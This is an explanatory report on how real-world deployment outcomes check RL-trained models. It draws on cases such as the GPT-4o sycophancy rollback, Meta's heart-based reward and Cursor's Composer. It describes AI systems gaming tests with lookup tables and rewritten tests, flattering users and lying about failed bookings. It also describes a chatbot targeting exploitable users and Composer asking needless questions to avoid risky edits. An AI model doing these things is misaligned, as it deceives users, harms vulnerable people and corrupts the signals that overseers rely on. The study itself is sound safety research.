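# Real-world deployment outcomes as the final check on learned behaviour

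## Checking a trained model by what happens after release

Post-deployment evaluation means judging an AI system by what happens once people use it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes it as monitoring to compare real-world outcomes with earlier risk analyses and look for new risks. A deployment outcome is anything that happens because someone used a released system, such as a bug, a loss, a crash or a completed job. These outcomes are particularly useful for checking models trained by reinforcement learning (RL). RL scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely, but a model can score well for the wrong reason.

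Suppose a developer trains a model to repair software. The model receives a description of a bug and edits the program, then the developer's system runs automatic tests and gives a reward if all of them pass. The developer wants a working program and uses the tests as a proxy, a measurable stand-in for it. The model can pass the tests without working out a repair. It can copy the official fix from the project's stored history, rewrite the tests, or add a special case for the exact inputs in the tests. Behaviour that earns reward without doing what the developer meant to encourage is called an exploit, or reward hack. NIST, the US standards agency, notes that developers have begun to encounter such behaviour as they turn to reinforcement learning for software work.

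Exploits can make up a large part of what training reinforces. *Maco-RL* (2026) describes an early run in which a model copied exposed solutions in 12.33 per cent of its attempts on one set of coding tasks, but in 42.84 per cent of the attempts that earned reward. Other cases are harder to spot. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined 873 solutions from the training data of an open coding model that had passed their tests but differed in their text from the official fix. An AI reviewer judged 6.9 per cent of them to be wrong. One wrong fix skipped the exact path that the test checked, and another recognised the test's random seeds and looked up the answers in a table. The percentage is less reliable than the examples, because no person labelled the cases and a second AI reviewer marked more of them as wrong.

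### How a patch can move the problem

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes two repairs. If the reward is at fault, the developer changes what is rewarded; if the training environment has a gap, such as a readable copy of the answer, the developer closes it. Either repair leaves most of the original incentive in place. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article from an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, explains that if a developer penalises one behaviour, the next-best behaviour may be a close variant that escapes the penalty. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* adds that the penalised behaviour probably scored highly under the original reward, and similar behaviours may well do the same. Exploit migration is the replacement of a penalised exploit with another that the penalty does not cover.

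In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) produced something like this in simulation. They trained a model to propose strategies inside simulated rule systems, including drug patents and airline ticketing. After each round they wrote a prohibition against every successful loophole, and strategies that broke a prohibition received no reward. They ran this process for 100 rounds in five of the systems. The best scores levelled off early, but the model kept finding new loopholes until the end, and its later strategies often complied with the wording of a prohibition while keeping the mechanism behind the original loophole. Multiplying the penalties by as much as twenty delayed the first loophole but had little effect on how many the model eventually found. Because a language model played the part of society, the experiment is evidence that migration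 can happen under pressure, but it doesn't show how often it happens in commercial training.

Exploits can also change without a patch, so a new exploit that appears after a patch was not necessarily caused by it. In an experiment in *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a coding model first rewrote its tests, but this mostly earned no reward because its own solutions failed the rewritten versions. The model then shifted to honest attempts, which also earned little reward, and went back to rewriting tests in a different way.

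### Layered checks and the regress of proxies

Developers respond by using a series of checks, each more accurate than the last but requiring more time and compute. The first is the training reward, which has to be quick to compute because RL scores very many attempts. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Team, rates any such check on three properties: whether it can run at the scale of training, how much of the user's intent it captures, and whether it holds up as the model improves. Automatic tests scale well and hold up fairly well, but they capture little of the user's intent. They run the finished code and don't show how the model arrived at it. An AI judge captures more of the intent but is easier to fool. When the Qwen Team trained models on web-page tasks with a judge that looked at screenshots and source code, the models learned to raise their scores by writing longer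 and longer code.

Held-out tests, which the model never has access to, cost more because somebody must write them and keep them secret. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks with visible tests for single features and hidden tests that combined those features. On one task OpenAI's agent Codex had to build a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. It produced a 2,900-line lookup table of precomputed answers, which passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had been a real compiler, with 53 per cent on the visible tests and 43 per cent on the hidden ones, and the search procedure dropped it for the table because the table's visible score was higher. (The agent was searching against the tests here, with no training involved.)

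The hidden tests exposed the table completely. But they are a finite list, as Zhao and colleagues acknowledge, and a program can pass all of them and still fail in use. Showing the agent more tests does not reliably help. When the researchers added combined-feature tests to the visible set, the gap between visible and hidden scores shrank from 35 points to 9 on a database task but grew by 25 points on the compiler.

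Human reviewers can judge things that tests don't cover, such as whether a fix deals with the cause of a bug, whether it opens a security hole, and whether anyone could maintain the code. But review takes time. Rajan cites the maintainers of SWE-bench Pro, a set of 731 coding tasks, who spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of them, or about 50 minutes per task. Reviewers who face more code than they can read will judge it by what is quick to check, so their approval also becomes a proxy, a measure of whether the code looked right to a busy person.

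Deployment outcomes are the last check on a trained model, and failures at this stage do the most damage because some of it falls on users. But these outcomes cover real work under real conditions, including uses that no tester imagined. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, the evidence consists of data on where companies have built a model into products, data on how people use those products, and reports of harm. All three reach the developer as records, which have their own faults.

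People add each layer of checking because they distrust the one beneath it, and they then have the same reason to distrust the new layer. Rajan's repair work shows how quickly this regress of proxies builds. When a test suite accepted a wrong fix, a language model wrote an extra test to catch it. But 61.9 per cent of the extra tests also rejected the official fix, so a filter discarded those. An AI judge then decided which of the remaining tests would block the wrong fix. Rajan could check 42 of the judge's approvals by running the code, and 16 were wrong.

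Deployment outcomes seem to be the final check because they are themselves the events that tests and reviewers try to predict, such as a server crashing in use. The Qwen Team makes a related argument for users, whom it calls "the most faithful verifiers" because the original intention was theirs.

### Outcomes and outcome signals

Developers seldom observe an outcome directly. They usually see an outcome signal, which is a recorded trace of the outcome, such as a complaint, a rating, an incident report or a revert (a programmer's undoing of a change). These signals can be wrong or missing.

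*The Verification Horizon* gives an idea of the scale of both problems. The Qwen Team collected conversations between senior engineers at its own company and a coding assistant, and had a language model label each engineer's reply as approval, rejection or neither. Excluding opening requests, 76.6 per cent of the replies were neutral, 20.0 per cent negative and 3.5 per cent positive. Engineers who get working code mostly just ask for the next thing, though the labelling model was also told to choose "neutral" when in doubt, which must account for some of the neutral labels. The model also recorded whether the engineer's criticism was fair, because people sometimes reject a reply that did exactly what they had asked.

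Public records of harm are even less complete. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (2025) explains that the OECD's AI incident monitor gathers news headlines, so it mainly records what journalists covered. In medicine, *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) considers complaints and reports of serious events unlikely to be enough on their own, and adds that organisations often keep their data separate. Even if outcomes are the final check on a model, the evidence about those outcomes needs checking too.

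### A count that misleads

Even a perfect signal can mislead if it measures something too narrow. In an invented example, a coding assistant has two bad habits. In exploit A, it deletes a check that its code would fail. In exploit B, it leaves the check alone and writes code that hides the error. Users complain about A, so the developer adds a penalty for A and releases a new version. No reply contains both exploits, and there are no other failures.

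| Failures per 100,000 replies | Before the patch | After the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit A (on the developer's list) | 40 | 5 |
| Exploit B (not on the list) | 10 | 45 |
| All failures | 50 | 50 |

After the patch, users are just as likely as before to receive bad code, but a developer who counts only A finds a fall of 87.5 per cent and concludes that the patch worked. Users may be worse off, because a hidden error can take longer to find than a deleted check. An outcome check therefore has to measure overall failure, for example by sampling replies at random and judging whether each one did what the user needed, rather than looking for known exploits. It should also give more weight to more harmful failures.

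Published results can have the same ambiguity. The Qwen Team built a monitor that penalised known shortcuts during training, and the share of coding tasks that its model passed by using a shortcut fell from 28.57 to 0.56 per cent, as measured by the same monitor. The share of "clean" passes rose from 40.22 to 60.53 per cent, but a pass counted as clean if the monitor had not flagged it, even if the model had used a shortcut missing from the monitor's list. The team periodically looked for new shortcuts and added them to the list, which makes it less likely that the model simply switched to unlisted ones. An independent count of wrong solutions would have shown whether the model was taking fewer shortcuts or using ones the monitor missed.

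### Four difficulties with late evidence

Delay is the time from a model's release to a reliable diagnosis of what it did wrong. A bug may go unnoticed for months, and an engineer may then need weeks to trace it to the model. By then the developer may have replaced the model.

Serious failures may be too rare to appear in the available data. For example, if 50 in every 100,000 replies were serious failures, a random sample of 1,000 replies would have about a 61 per cent chance of containing none.

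Confounding means that something other than the learned behaviour also changed the outcome. If users bring harder problems in the same month that a new version is released, failures can rise even though the model has improved. A before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the new version from the effect of the harder problems.

A selection effect is a distortion caused by records that include only some uses or failures. For example, complaint records include the angry users who write in but miss the puzzled ones who leave. Complaints may also drop because the people most likely to complain have left.

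### How an outcome gets back into training

The most direct method is to use the outcome signal as the reward. The Qwen Team used a version of this method, training its assistant on engineers' reactions to produce more of the kind of work they had approved and less of the kind they had rejected. On one internal coding benchmark, the score rose to 28.1 per cent, compared with 14.8 per cent for ordinary training on the same conversations. A benchmark is still a set of tests, so the gain doesn't show whether engineers later encountered fewer faults.

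An outcome can instead expose a faulty reward, which the developer then repairs. For instance, OpenAI traced ChatGPT's habit of bringing up goblins to a reward. The developer can also filter out training examples that ended badly. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compares filtering with a penalty during RL. Filtering requires knowing once, in advance, which examples truly succeeded, whereas the penalty requires that knowledge throughout training. The paper recommends filtering wherever a single round of checking is feasible. But rejected work evidently can still contain a good deal worth learning. When the Qwen Team ignored every stretch of work that an engineer had rejected, the average score on three benchmarks fell from 41.8 to 37.2 per cent. When it gave those stretches a little less weight instead, the score rose to 44.4 per cent.

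Developers can also turn a failure into a new test, provided the test accepts a correct solution and rejects the faulty one. Rajan obtained tests that met both conditions for 290 of 324 wrong fixes in one training set. Sometimes the right response to an outcome is to stop training or withdraw a model, as when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025.

These routes affect an outcome's value as a check in different ways. A complaint rate is informative about a model whose training did not use complaints. Once complaints lower the reward, training favours whatever reduces them, whether that is better code or code whose faults surface after the user has stopped paying attention. The complaint rate then has the same weakness as the original tests. Liu and colleagues warn of this loop, in which deployment outcomes enter later training and reinforce the exploits that produced them. They call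 for explicit audits of outcomes and independent adversarial review before such data is used in training.

The other ways of responding to deployment outcomes also make the record less independent of training, but more slowly. Adding a new test brings one failure into training and leaves the rest of the record untouched. Repeatedly withdrawing models also has some effect, because keeping only the versions with few complaints selects for few complaints, even if complaints are never used as a reward. A developer who trains on users' reactions needs a second record that is not used in training or release decisions, such as a random sample of finished jobs that engineers inspect months later.

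## User ratings and user complaints in the GPT-4o sycophancy rollback

In April 2025 OpenAI trained a new version of GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, partly on users' ratings. OpenAI then relied on users' approval when deciding to release it. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong or about to do something unwise. Users complained at once, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

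### The update and the decision to release it

OpenAI published two accounts of the episode. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which VentureBeat (2025) dates to 29 April, it admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), followed on 2 May. Each change in the update had looked beneficial on its own. The changes involved user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and newer data, among other things, and one added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI already trained its models on several rewards at once, and it believes the changes together weakened the primary one, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

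Adding a new reward can weaken the effect of an old one, even if the old one is unchanged, because training responds to the total. Suppose an honest reply scores 1 point more than a flattering reply on the primary reward, but 3 points less on users' ratings. (The numbers are invented, as OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights.) If ratings count for a quarter as much as the primary reward, the honest reply's total is 0.25 points higher. If they count for half as much, the flattering reply's total is 0.5 points higher. A fairly small change in the weights can therefore reverse which reply training favours, and several changes can do this together even if none would alone.

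OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in the New York Times, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that OpenAI's teams examined the components of the update and found that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Neither OpenAI nor the newspaper describes retraining the model without the new reward, which would have tested the explanation directly.

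Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared sets of prompts, generally looked good. None of the evaluations in its release process measured sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the update to a small group of users and comparing the results with those of users who still had the old version. The users who tried the update liked it.

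According to OpenAI, some of its expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, however, recall that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. If they are right, people at OpenAI had diagnosed the fault before the release. Either way, the company chose to follow the A/B result over the testers' opinion, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

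OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was telling them they were geniuses. When one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

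### Why the A/B test could not check the reward

Ratings are a weak check on a model trained to earn them, because a thumbs-up can mean that a reply was useful or only that it was pleasant to read. The A/B test could still have caught a model that users disliked, but users' liking for flattery distorted the test in the same direction as the reward.

Besides thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, OpenAI looks at which of two replies users prefer and how they use the product. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users given the new version in the test were more likely to come back daily. Daily return seems to be a more independent measure than ratings, since someone might enjoy a flattering reply and still decide that the chatbot isn't worth opening the next day, but flattery may also bring people back.

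In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those given the sycophantic chatbot rated its replies 9 per cent higher, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. They also rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. A developer comparing the two chatbots on ratings, trust and willingness to return would have released the sycophantic one. The experiment measured intentions after a single conversation, so it doesn't show how the conflicts turned out or whether participants would have used the chatbot again.

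Meta has published a case in which the same user reaction was both the reward and the main A/B measure. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to score each reply by its predicted chance of receiving a heart, a reaction available to users of Meta's chatbot. They then trained three versions of a chatbot with the same weights for helpfulness (0.7) and safety (0.3) but different weights for predicted hearts (0, 0.1 or 0.3).

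In an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with the heaviest weight on hearts received 28 per cent more hearts than the version trained without them. But its average helpfulness score, which came from a reward model trained on expert preferences, was 16 per cent lower. Users often leave a heart as they end a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The model learned to use the word more often, and the share of replies containing it rose from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent. In some conversations, the model said goodbye turn after turn while the user was still writing.

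The gain was also small in absolute terms. Only about 0.1 per cent of replies originally received a heart, so a rise of 28 per cent means 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. About 2,080 more replies per 100,000 contained "bye". The heart count showed only the improvement, and the researchers had to read the replies to understand what had changed. They preferred the middle version, which received 9.7 per cent more hearts and was 4 per cent less helpful.

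Han and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.95 between the reward model's scores and the results of live tests for ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained directly for hearts. They recommend using the scores to screen releases, alongside separate checks on helpfulness, factuality and safety. Those checks are essential because the scores already predict hearts so well that counting hearts in live tests adds little information.

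### An earlier experiment with simulated users

In November 2024, five months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, showed how far training on user ratings could go. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model whose safety training made it almost entirely well behaved in their settings. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers updated the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, a training method that needs only a good or bad label for each example, much like a thumb. The updated chatbot then talked to more simulated users, and the cycle began again. (Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, runs a similar cycle with real users of its Composer model.)

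The experiment covered four kinds of conversation, with 128,000 different openings in total:

| Conversation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful desire, such as drug use | To encourage the desire |
| Booking | Silence about a booking error they couldn't see | To claim that the booking had succeeded, or to steer the user away from it |
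| Advice on a risky act | A good experience after going ahead | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | Agreement with their opinions | To agree with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. It also appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, including the largest, with 27 billion parameters.

In these runs every simulated user would reward harmful replies. Williams and colleagues considered this unrealistic for therapy, so they repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population in which as few as 2 per cent of users were exploitable in this way. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from background information, and it encouraged their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The background information implied that the exploitable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot,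 but the result held when the researchers left such descriptions out.

Harm that falls on 2 per cent of users is easy to miss. When 2 per cent of users were exploitable, the trained model scored no differently from the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity. A reviewer who read 50 random therapy conversations would have about a 36 per cent chance of finding no exploitable user. An A/B test would probably make the new model look better, since the exploitable users would give higher ratings and the others would notice no change.

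Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the damage. Adding ordinary safety examples improved scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests but did little to reduce the damage, even when these examples made up 75 per cent of the training data. Using a second model to remove harmful conversations before training often helped. In the booking conversations, however, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of their trips instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather. This new behaviour, an example of exploit migration, is harder to detect than the lie, because a user would eventually discover that a booking didn't exist.

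The simulation shows what training does if some users reward harmful replies, but not how many real users do. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, provide some evidence from Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to leave value judgements and personal decisions to the chatbot. In a sample of 1.5 million conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential for distorted beliefs. Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe signs of any of these problems received a thumbs-up more often than average. This is only a correlation, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, but real ratings seem to favour some replies that training should discourage.

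### What the complaints caught

A user normally rates a reply before acting on it. One compliment can seem friendly, but someone who receives several in a day, including one for a joke, can tell that the chatbot praises everything. People who complained about the April update could draw on several conversations and on their memory of the previous version. Their complaints were also more independent of training than the A/B test, because OpenAI had not trained the model to avoid public criticism.

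The complaints began as soon as the update reached everyone, so it is unlikely that something else caused them. They described behaviour that anyone could reproduce, and they established that the new version was too sycophantic. They couldn't show which change in the update was responsible, so OpenAI had to work that out from its own records. They also didn't show how the flattery had affected people's lives, since most users had had the update for only a few days. Finding that out requires feedback from people who have seen the consequences of the advice they took.

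The version that OpenAI restored suggests that user complaints might not have caught a slower change. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it dated from late March and was itself one of the updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI kept it because going back further would have meant losing gains in maths, science and coding. The complaints led OpenAI to reverse a sudden increase in sycophancy, but a milder form remained the default for hundreds of millions of people.

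An earlier warning about that milder form had not looked like a complaint. In March, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries later found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. How far the chatbot caused such crises is disputed, and some of these people might have become ill anyway. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so it had little chance of seeing a pattern.

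People are also unlikely to complain about a chatbot that confirms a belief they still hold. Sharma and colleagues found some users who had adopted false beliefs with Claude's encouragement and acted on them, for instance by ending relationships or moving house. Most of them expressed continued belief rather than regret. By contrast, users who had sent personal messages written by Claude often regretted it immediately. Complaints could therefore reveal the second problem much sooner than the first. (The researchers could see regret only if a user mentioned it in the same conversation, so some of the believers may have changed their minds later.)

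Such harm is also hard to detect because it is rare. After releasing GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07 per cent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a new version raised that rate by a tenth, an A/B test at the usual 5 per cent significance level would need about 2.4 million users in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the change. If the rate doubled, about 34,000 in each group would be enough. ChatGPT has enough users for either test, but OpenAI would have to count signs of distress and wait long enough for them to develop.

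Some complaints pushed OpenAI in the opposite direction. GPT-5 was less validating than GPT-4o, and Platformer, a technology newsletter, reported a large backlash when OpenAI cut off access to GPT-4o at the launch. Altman then restored it for paying subscribers. When OpenAI announced that it would retire the model in February 2026, users protested again, partly because they found its successor cold. Fortune (2026) reported that about 100,000 people, or 0.1 per cent of daily users, still used GPT-4o every day. A developer who followed complaints alone would have withdrawn the April update for being too agreeable and GPT-5 for not being agreeable enough. Some of the users who wanted GPT-4o back may have had a point, since a chatbot can be warm without being sycophantic, but a count of complaints doesn't show how many of them missed the warmth and how many missed being told they were right.

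### Changes to the release process

OpenAI promised to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B test results look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. The power to block a release addresses the April mistake most directly, because it would let the testers' doubts outweigh favourable ratings. Outsiders can't easily verify that OpenAI uses this power, since the public seldom hears about updates a company decides not to release.

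Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that psychiatrists at Stanford and the child-advocacy group Common Sense Media found in October 2025 that GPT-5 was better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, but still missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. OpenAI had also been working with mental health experts and retraining its models during those months, so the improvement can't be credited to the new release process alone.

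The company's measures of success changed less. *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (OpenAI, 2025), published in August, played down time spent in the product but said the company still tracked whether users returned daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. Yet OpenAI's own study of emotional use had found that extended daily use was associated with worse outcomes. That correlation makes frequent return a doubtful measure of benefit, although it doesn't show that heavy use caused the harm. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a target of 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year.

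Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* that Altman declared a "code red" over competition from Google in December 2025 and told staff to concentrate on ChatGPT. Low (2025) reproduces more of their report in his blog post *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off*. Altman asked in his memo for "better use of user signals" so that OpenAI's models would lead LM Arena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' replies.

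People who had worked on GPT-4o told the reporters that its training relied heavily on such comparisons, which ChatGPT showed to users millions of times a day. Early versions trained this way had improved little on internal tests of science and reasoning, but daily users rose strikingly as a result of the approach. Some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe. OpenAI told the reporters that it had since limited the influence of user feedback in training and that it balances this feedback with expert review and other tests. If so, failing those other tests should be enough to stop a release, because OpenAI still trains on users' approval and still treats it as a success when they return.

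## Cursor's Composer, trained on its users' reactions

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, trains its coding model Composer on feedback implied by what users do next, whereas OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on ratings that users chose to give. Composer is an agent, meaning it handles requests by reading files, running commands and editing code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explained the training method, which Cursor calls real-time RL, in a company post, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Daily Dose of Data Science, a tutorial site, dates the post to March 2026.

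Composer first goes through RL on simulated coding tasks. A simulation can copy a user's computer fairly well, but the user's reactions are much harder to model. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's Federico Cassano says that a model can also sometimes tell a fake environment from a real one and tries tricks there to raise its reward. Real-time RL avoids both problems by using real users and real projects. But Cassano adds that it can only improve a model that is already good, because people won't use a bad one and so won't provide feedback.

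### The five-hour cycle

Each cycle has six steps:

1. Cursor serves the current version of Composer, called a checkpoint, to users.
2. The editor records how users respond, and Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from these interactions.
3. Cursor's software turns the responses into rewards.
4. The training program adjusts the model's weights to make high-reward behaviour more likely.
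5. Cursor runs regression tests, which look for anything that has got worse. They include CursorBench, a set of tasks taken from its own engineers' work.
6. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new checkpoint and starts again.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several checkpoints a day.

Cursor hasn't published the formula for the reward. Cassano declined to describe it, saying only that Cursor looks for signs that a user was "happy or sad" about what the model produced. *Continually improving our agent harness* (Heule and Katz) describes two such signs, which Cursor uses to compare versions of its product. One is edit persistence, or "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's changes that remain in the user's code after fixed intervals. The other is a language model's judgement, from the user's next message, of whether the user was satisfied. Moving on to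 the next feature probably means they were, and pasting in an error report probably means they weren't. Part of Composer's reward comes from its edits, so persistence may well be included, but Cursor hasn't confirmed this.

Edit persistence has some advantages over a thumbs-up as a reward. It takes no effort from users and covers those who never rate anything. The model is also less likely to earn it through flattery, because the user has to keep working with the code. But users may keep code they haven't read, or delete good code because their plans changed.

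The rule for recording a reaction also matters, because the model is trained to score well under it. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source system that applies a similar method to code completion. The system records a rejection if the user doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who spends twelve seconds reading a long suggestion before accepting it therefore counts as having rejected it, which could teach the model to write shorter suggestions.

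### Fresh data and large batches

Cursor first used the method on Tab, a smaller model that suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) gives a simplified version of the reward. A suggestion scores 0.75 if the user accepts it and −0.25 if the user rejects it, and showing nothing scores 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for a suggestion is 0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*), which equals *p* − 0.25. Tab therefore maximises its expected reward by making a suggestion when *p* is above 25 per cent and showing nothing when it is lower.

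The training method is a policy gradient, which samples the model's actions and makes each one more or less likely according to its reward. The calculation assumes that the data is on-policy, meaning that the actions came from the model now in training. Each update changes the model's behaviour, so the old sample no longer represents it. For example, if one checkpoint asked questions in 1 per cent of its replies and the next does so in 20 per cent, the old records contain little evidence of how users react to the extra questions. Jackson and colleagues warn that training on old data also makes it easier to push a behaviour beyond the point where it helps. Cursor therefore needs to release each checkpoint quickly and collect new data from it.

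Large batches are necessary because users' reactions are noisy. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplies computing infrastructure to Cursor, explains in the Sequoia Capital interview that a model in a simulation can make 16 or even 128 attempts at the same task. Comparing those attempts shows which approach worked best. With a real user, the model gets only one attempt at each task, and a bad reaction may be due to poor code, a hard problem or an unclear request. Averaging over many users reduces this noise, but halving the random error takes about four times as much data.

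### The A/B results

Cursor tested real-time RL on Composer 1.5 with users of Auto, a setting in which Cursor chooses the model. In the A/B test, edits persisted 2.28 per cent more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and latency fell by 10.3 per cent.

Jackson and colleagues give no error bars, sample sizes or starting rates, and they don't say how long the test lasted or when they checked whether edits had persisted. They also don't make clear whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. If users were dissatisfied in 10 per cent of follow-ups at the start, a relative fall of 3.13 per cent would mean 31 fewer such follow-ups per 10,000, but a fall of 3.13 percentage points would mean 313 fewer. Detecting the smaller change with 80 per cent probability would take about 142,000 follow-ups in each group. Cursor probably has enough users for that, so chance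 may not be the main worry.

Real-time RL seems to have helped Composer about as much as a tool that searches code by meaning had helped Cursor's agent. Naman Jain's *Improving agent with semantic search* assessed that tool earlier, using similar measures. According to AI Engineer (2026), a conference organiser, code retention was 2.6 per cent higher with the tool in projects of at least 1,000 files, and dissatisfied follow-ups were 2.2 per cent more common without it.

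A more serious limitation is that the A/B test, like Meta's count of hearts, measured reactions similar to those used in training. Cursor doesn't report whether the code later caused more bugs, security holes or reverts.

### Broken tool calls

Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing tool calls, which are short instructions in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded training examples that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, and so avoided a negative reward.

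The table shows why this paid, using invented rewards of +1 for success and −1 for failure.

| Expected reward | Task with a 90% chance of success | Task with a 20% chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| Valid attempt | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| Broken call, discarded | 0 | 0 |
| Broken call, after the fix | −1 | −1 |

A model can learn a behaviour from examples that never reach training, because in a simple policy gradient, discarding an example has the same effect as giving it a reward of 0. On the harder task, training kept penalising valid attempts, which made them less likely. Since the probabilities of all the model's possible actions must add up to one, other actions became more likely, including the broken call, which training never penalised.

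Cursor fixed this by including broken calls as negative examples. With the invented rewards, a valid attempt that has any chance of success is then better than a broken call.

Under both Tab's reward and Composer's faulty one, a model can score 0 by avoiding a risky action. This is useful for Tab, because a programmer loses little when a poor suggestion doesn't appear, but someone who has asked Composer to do a job is left without an answer.

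### Questions in place of edits

The second exploit was harder to recognise because the behaviour is often desirable. Composer should ask a question when a request is ambiguous. But Cursor's reward depended partly on the edits Composer made, so the model couldn't be punished for code it hadn't written. It learned to put off risky edits by asking for clarification. (OpenAI also treats needless requests for confirmation as a fault in its own models.)

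Suppose an edit scores +1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user rejects it, while a question scores 0. The last column shows one possible fix, a penalty of 0.5 for asking about a request that was already clear.

| Request | Chance that the user keeps the edit | Expected reward for editing | Reward for asking | Reward for asking, after a possible fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and easy | 90% | +0.8 | 0 | −0.5 |
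| Clear but difficult | 40% | −0.2 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Ambiguous | 20% | −0.6 | 0 | 0 |

In this example, the model always edits on easy requests. Before the fix, asking earns more reward than editing on both difficult and ambiguous requests. After the fix, it earns more only on ambiguous ones, provided the reward can distinguish necessary questions from needless ones. Cursor's real reward had a further quirk, which the company hasn't explained, so the incentive to ask never reversed. Jackson and colleagues say that editing would have fallen steeply if they had not intervened. They changed the reward to stabilise the rate of editing, but don't describe how.

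This exploit can also make edit persistence look better. For example, if Composer edits the code for 80 easy requests and 20 risky ones, and users keep 90 per cent of the easy edits and 40 per cent of the risky ones, they keep 80 of the 100 edits. If Composer instead asks a question on ten of the risky requests and makes no edit, users keep 76 of 90 edits. Persistence rises from 80 to 84.4 per cent, although users get four fewer useful changes. Latency may improve too, since asking a question usually takes less time than making an edit.

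Cursor doesn't say when the exploit appeared, so there's no evidence that it produced the A/B results for Composer 1.5. The number of edits in each group would help settle this. Cursor did publish the equivalent figure for Tab, whose new version made 21 per cent fewer suggestions and had a 28 per cent higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so users accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to ignore.

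### Whether real users expose reward hacks

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a greater risk in real-time RL, because a model can exploit a flaw in any step from recording a reaction to computing the final reward. But they argue that it is also harder to get away with. In simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done. If the reward captures what users want, they say, raising it must improve the model, and each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

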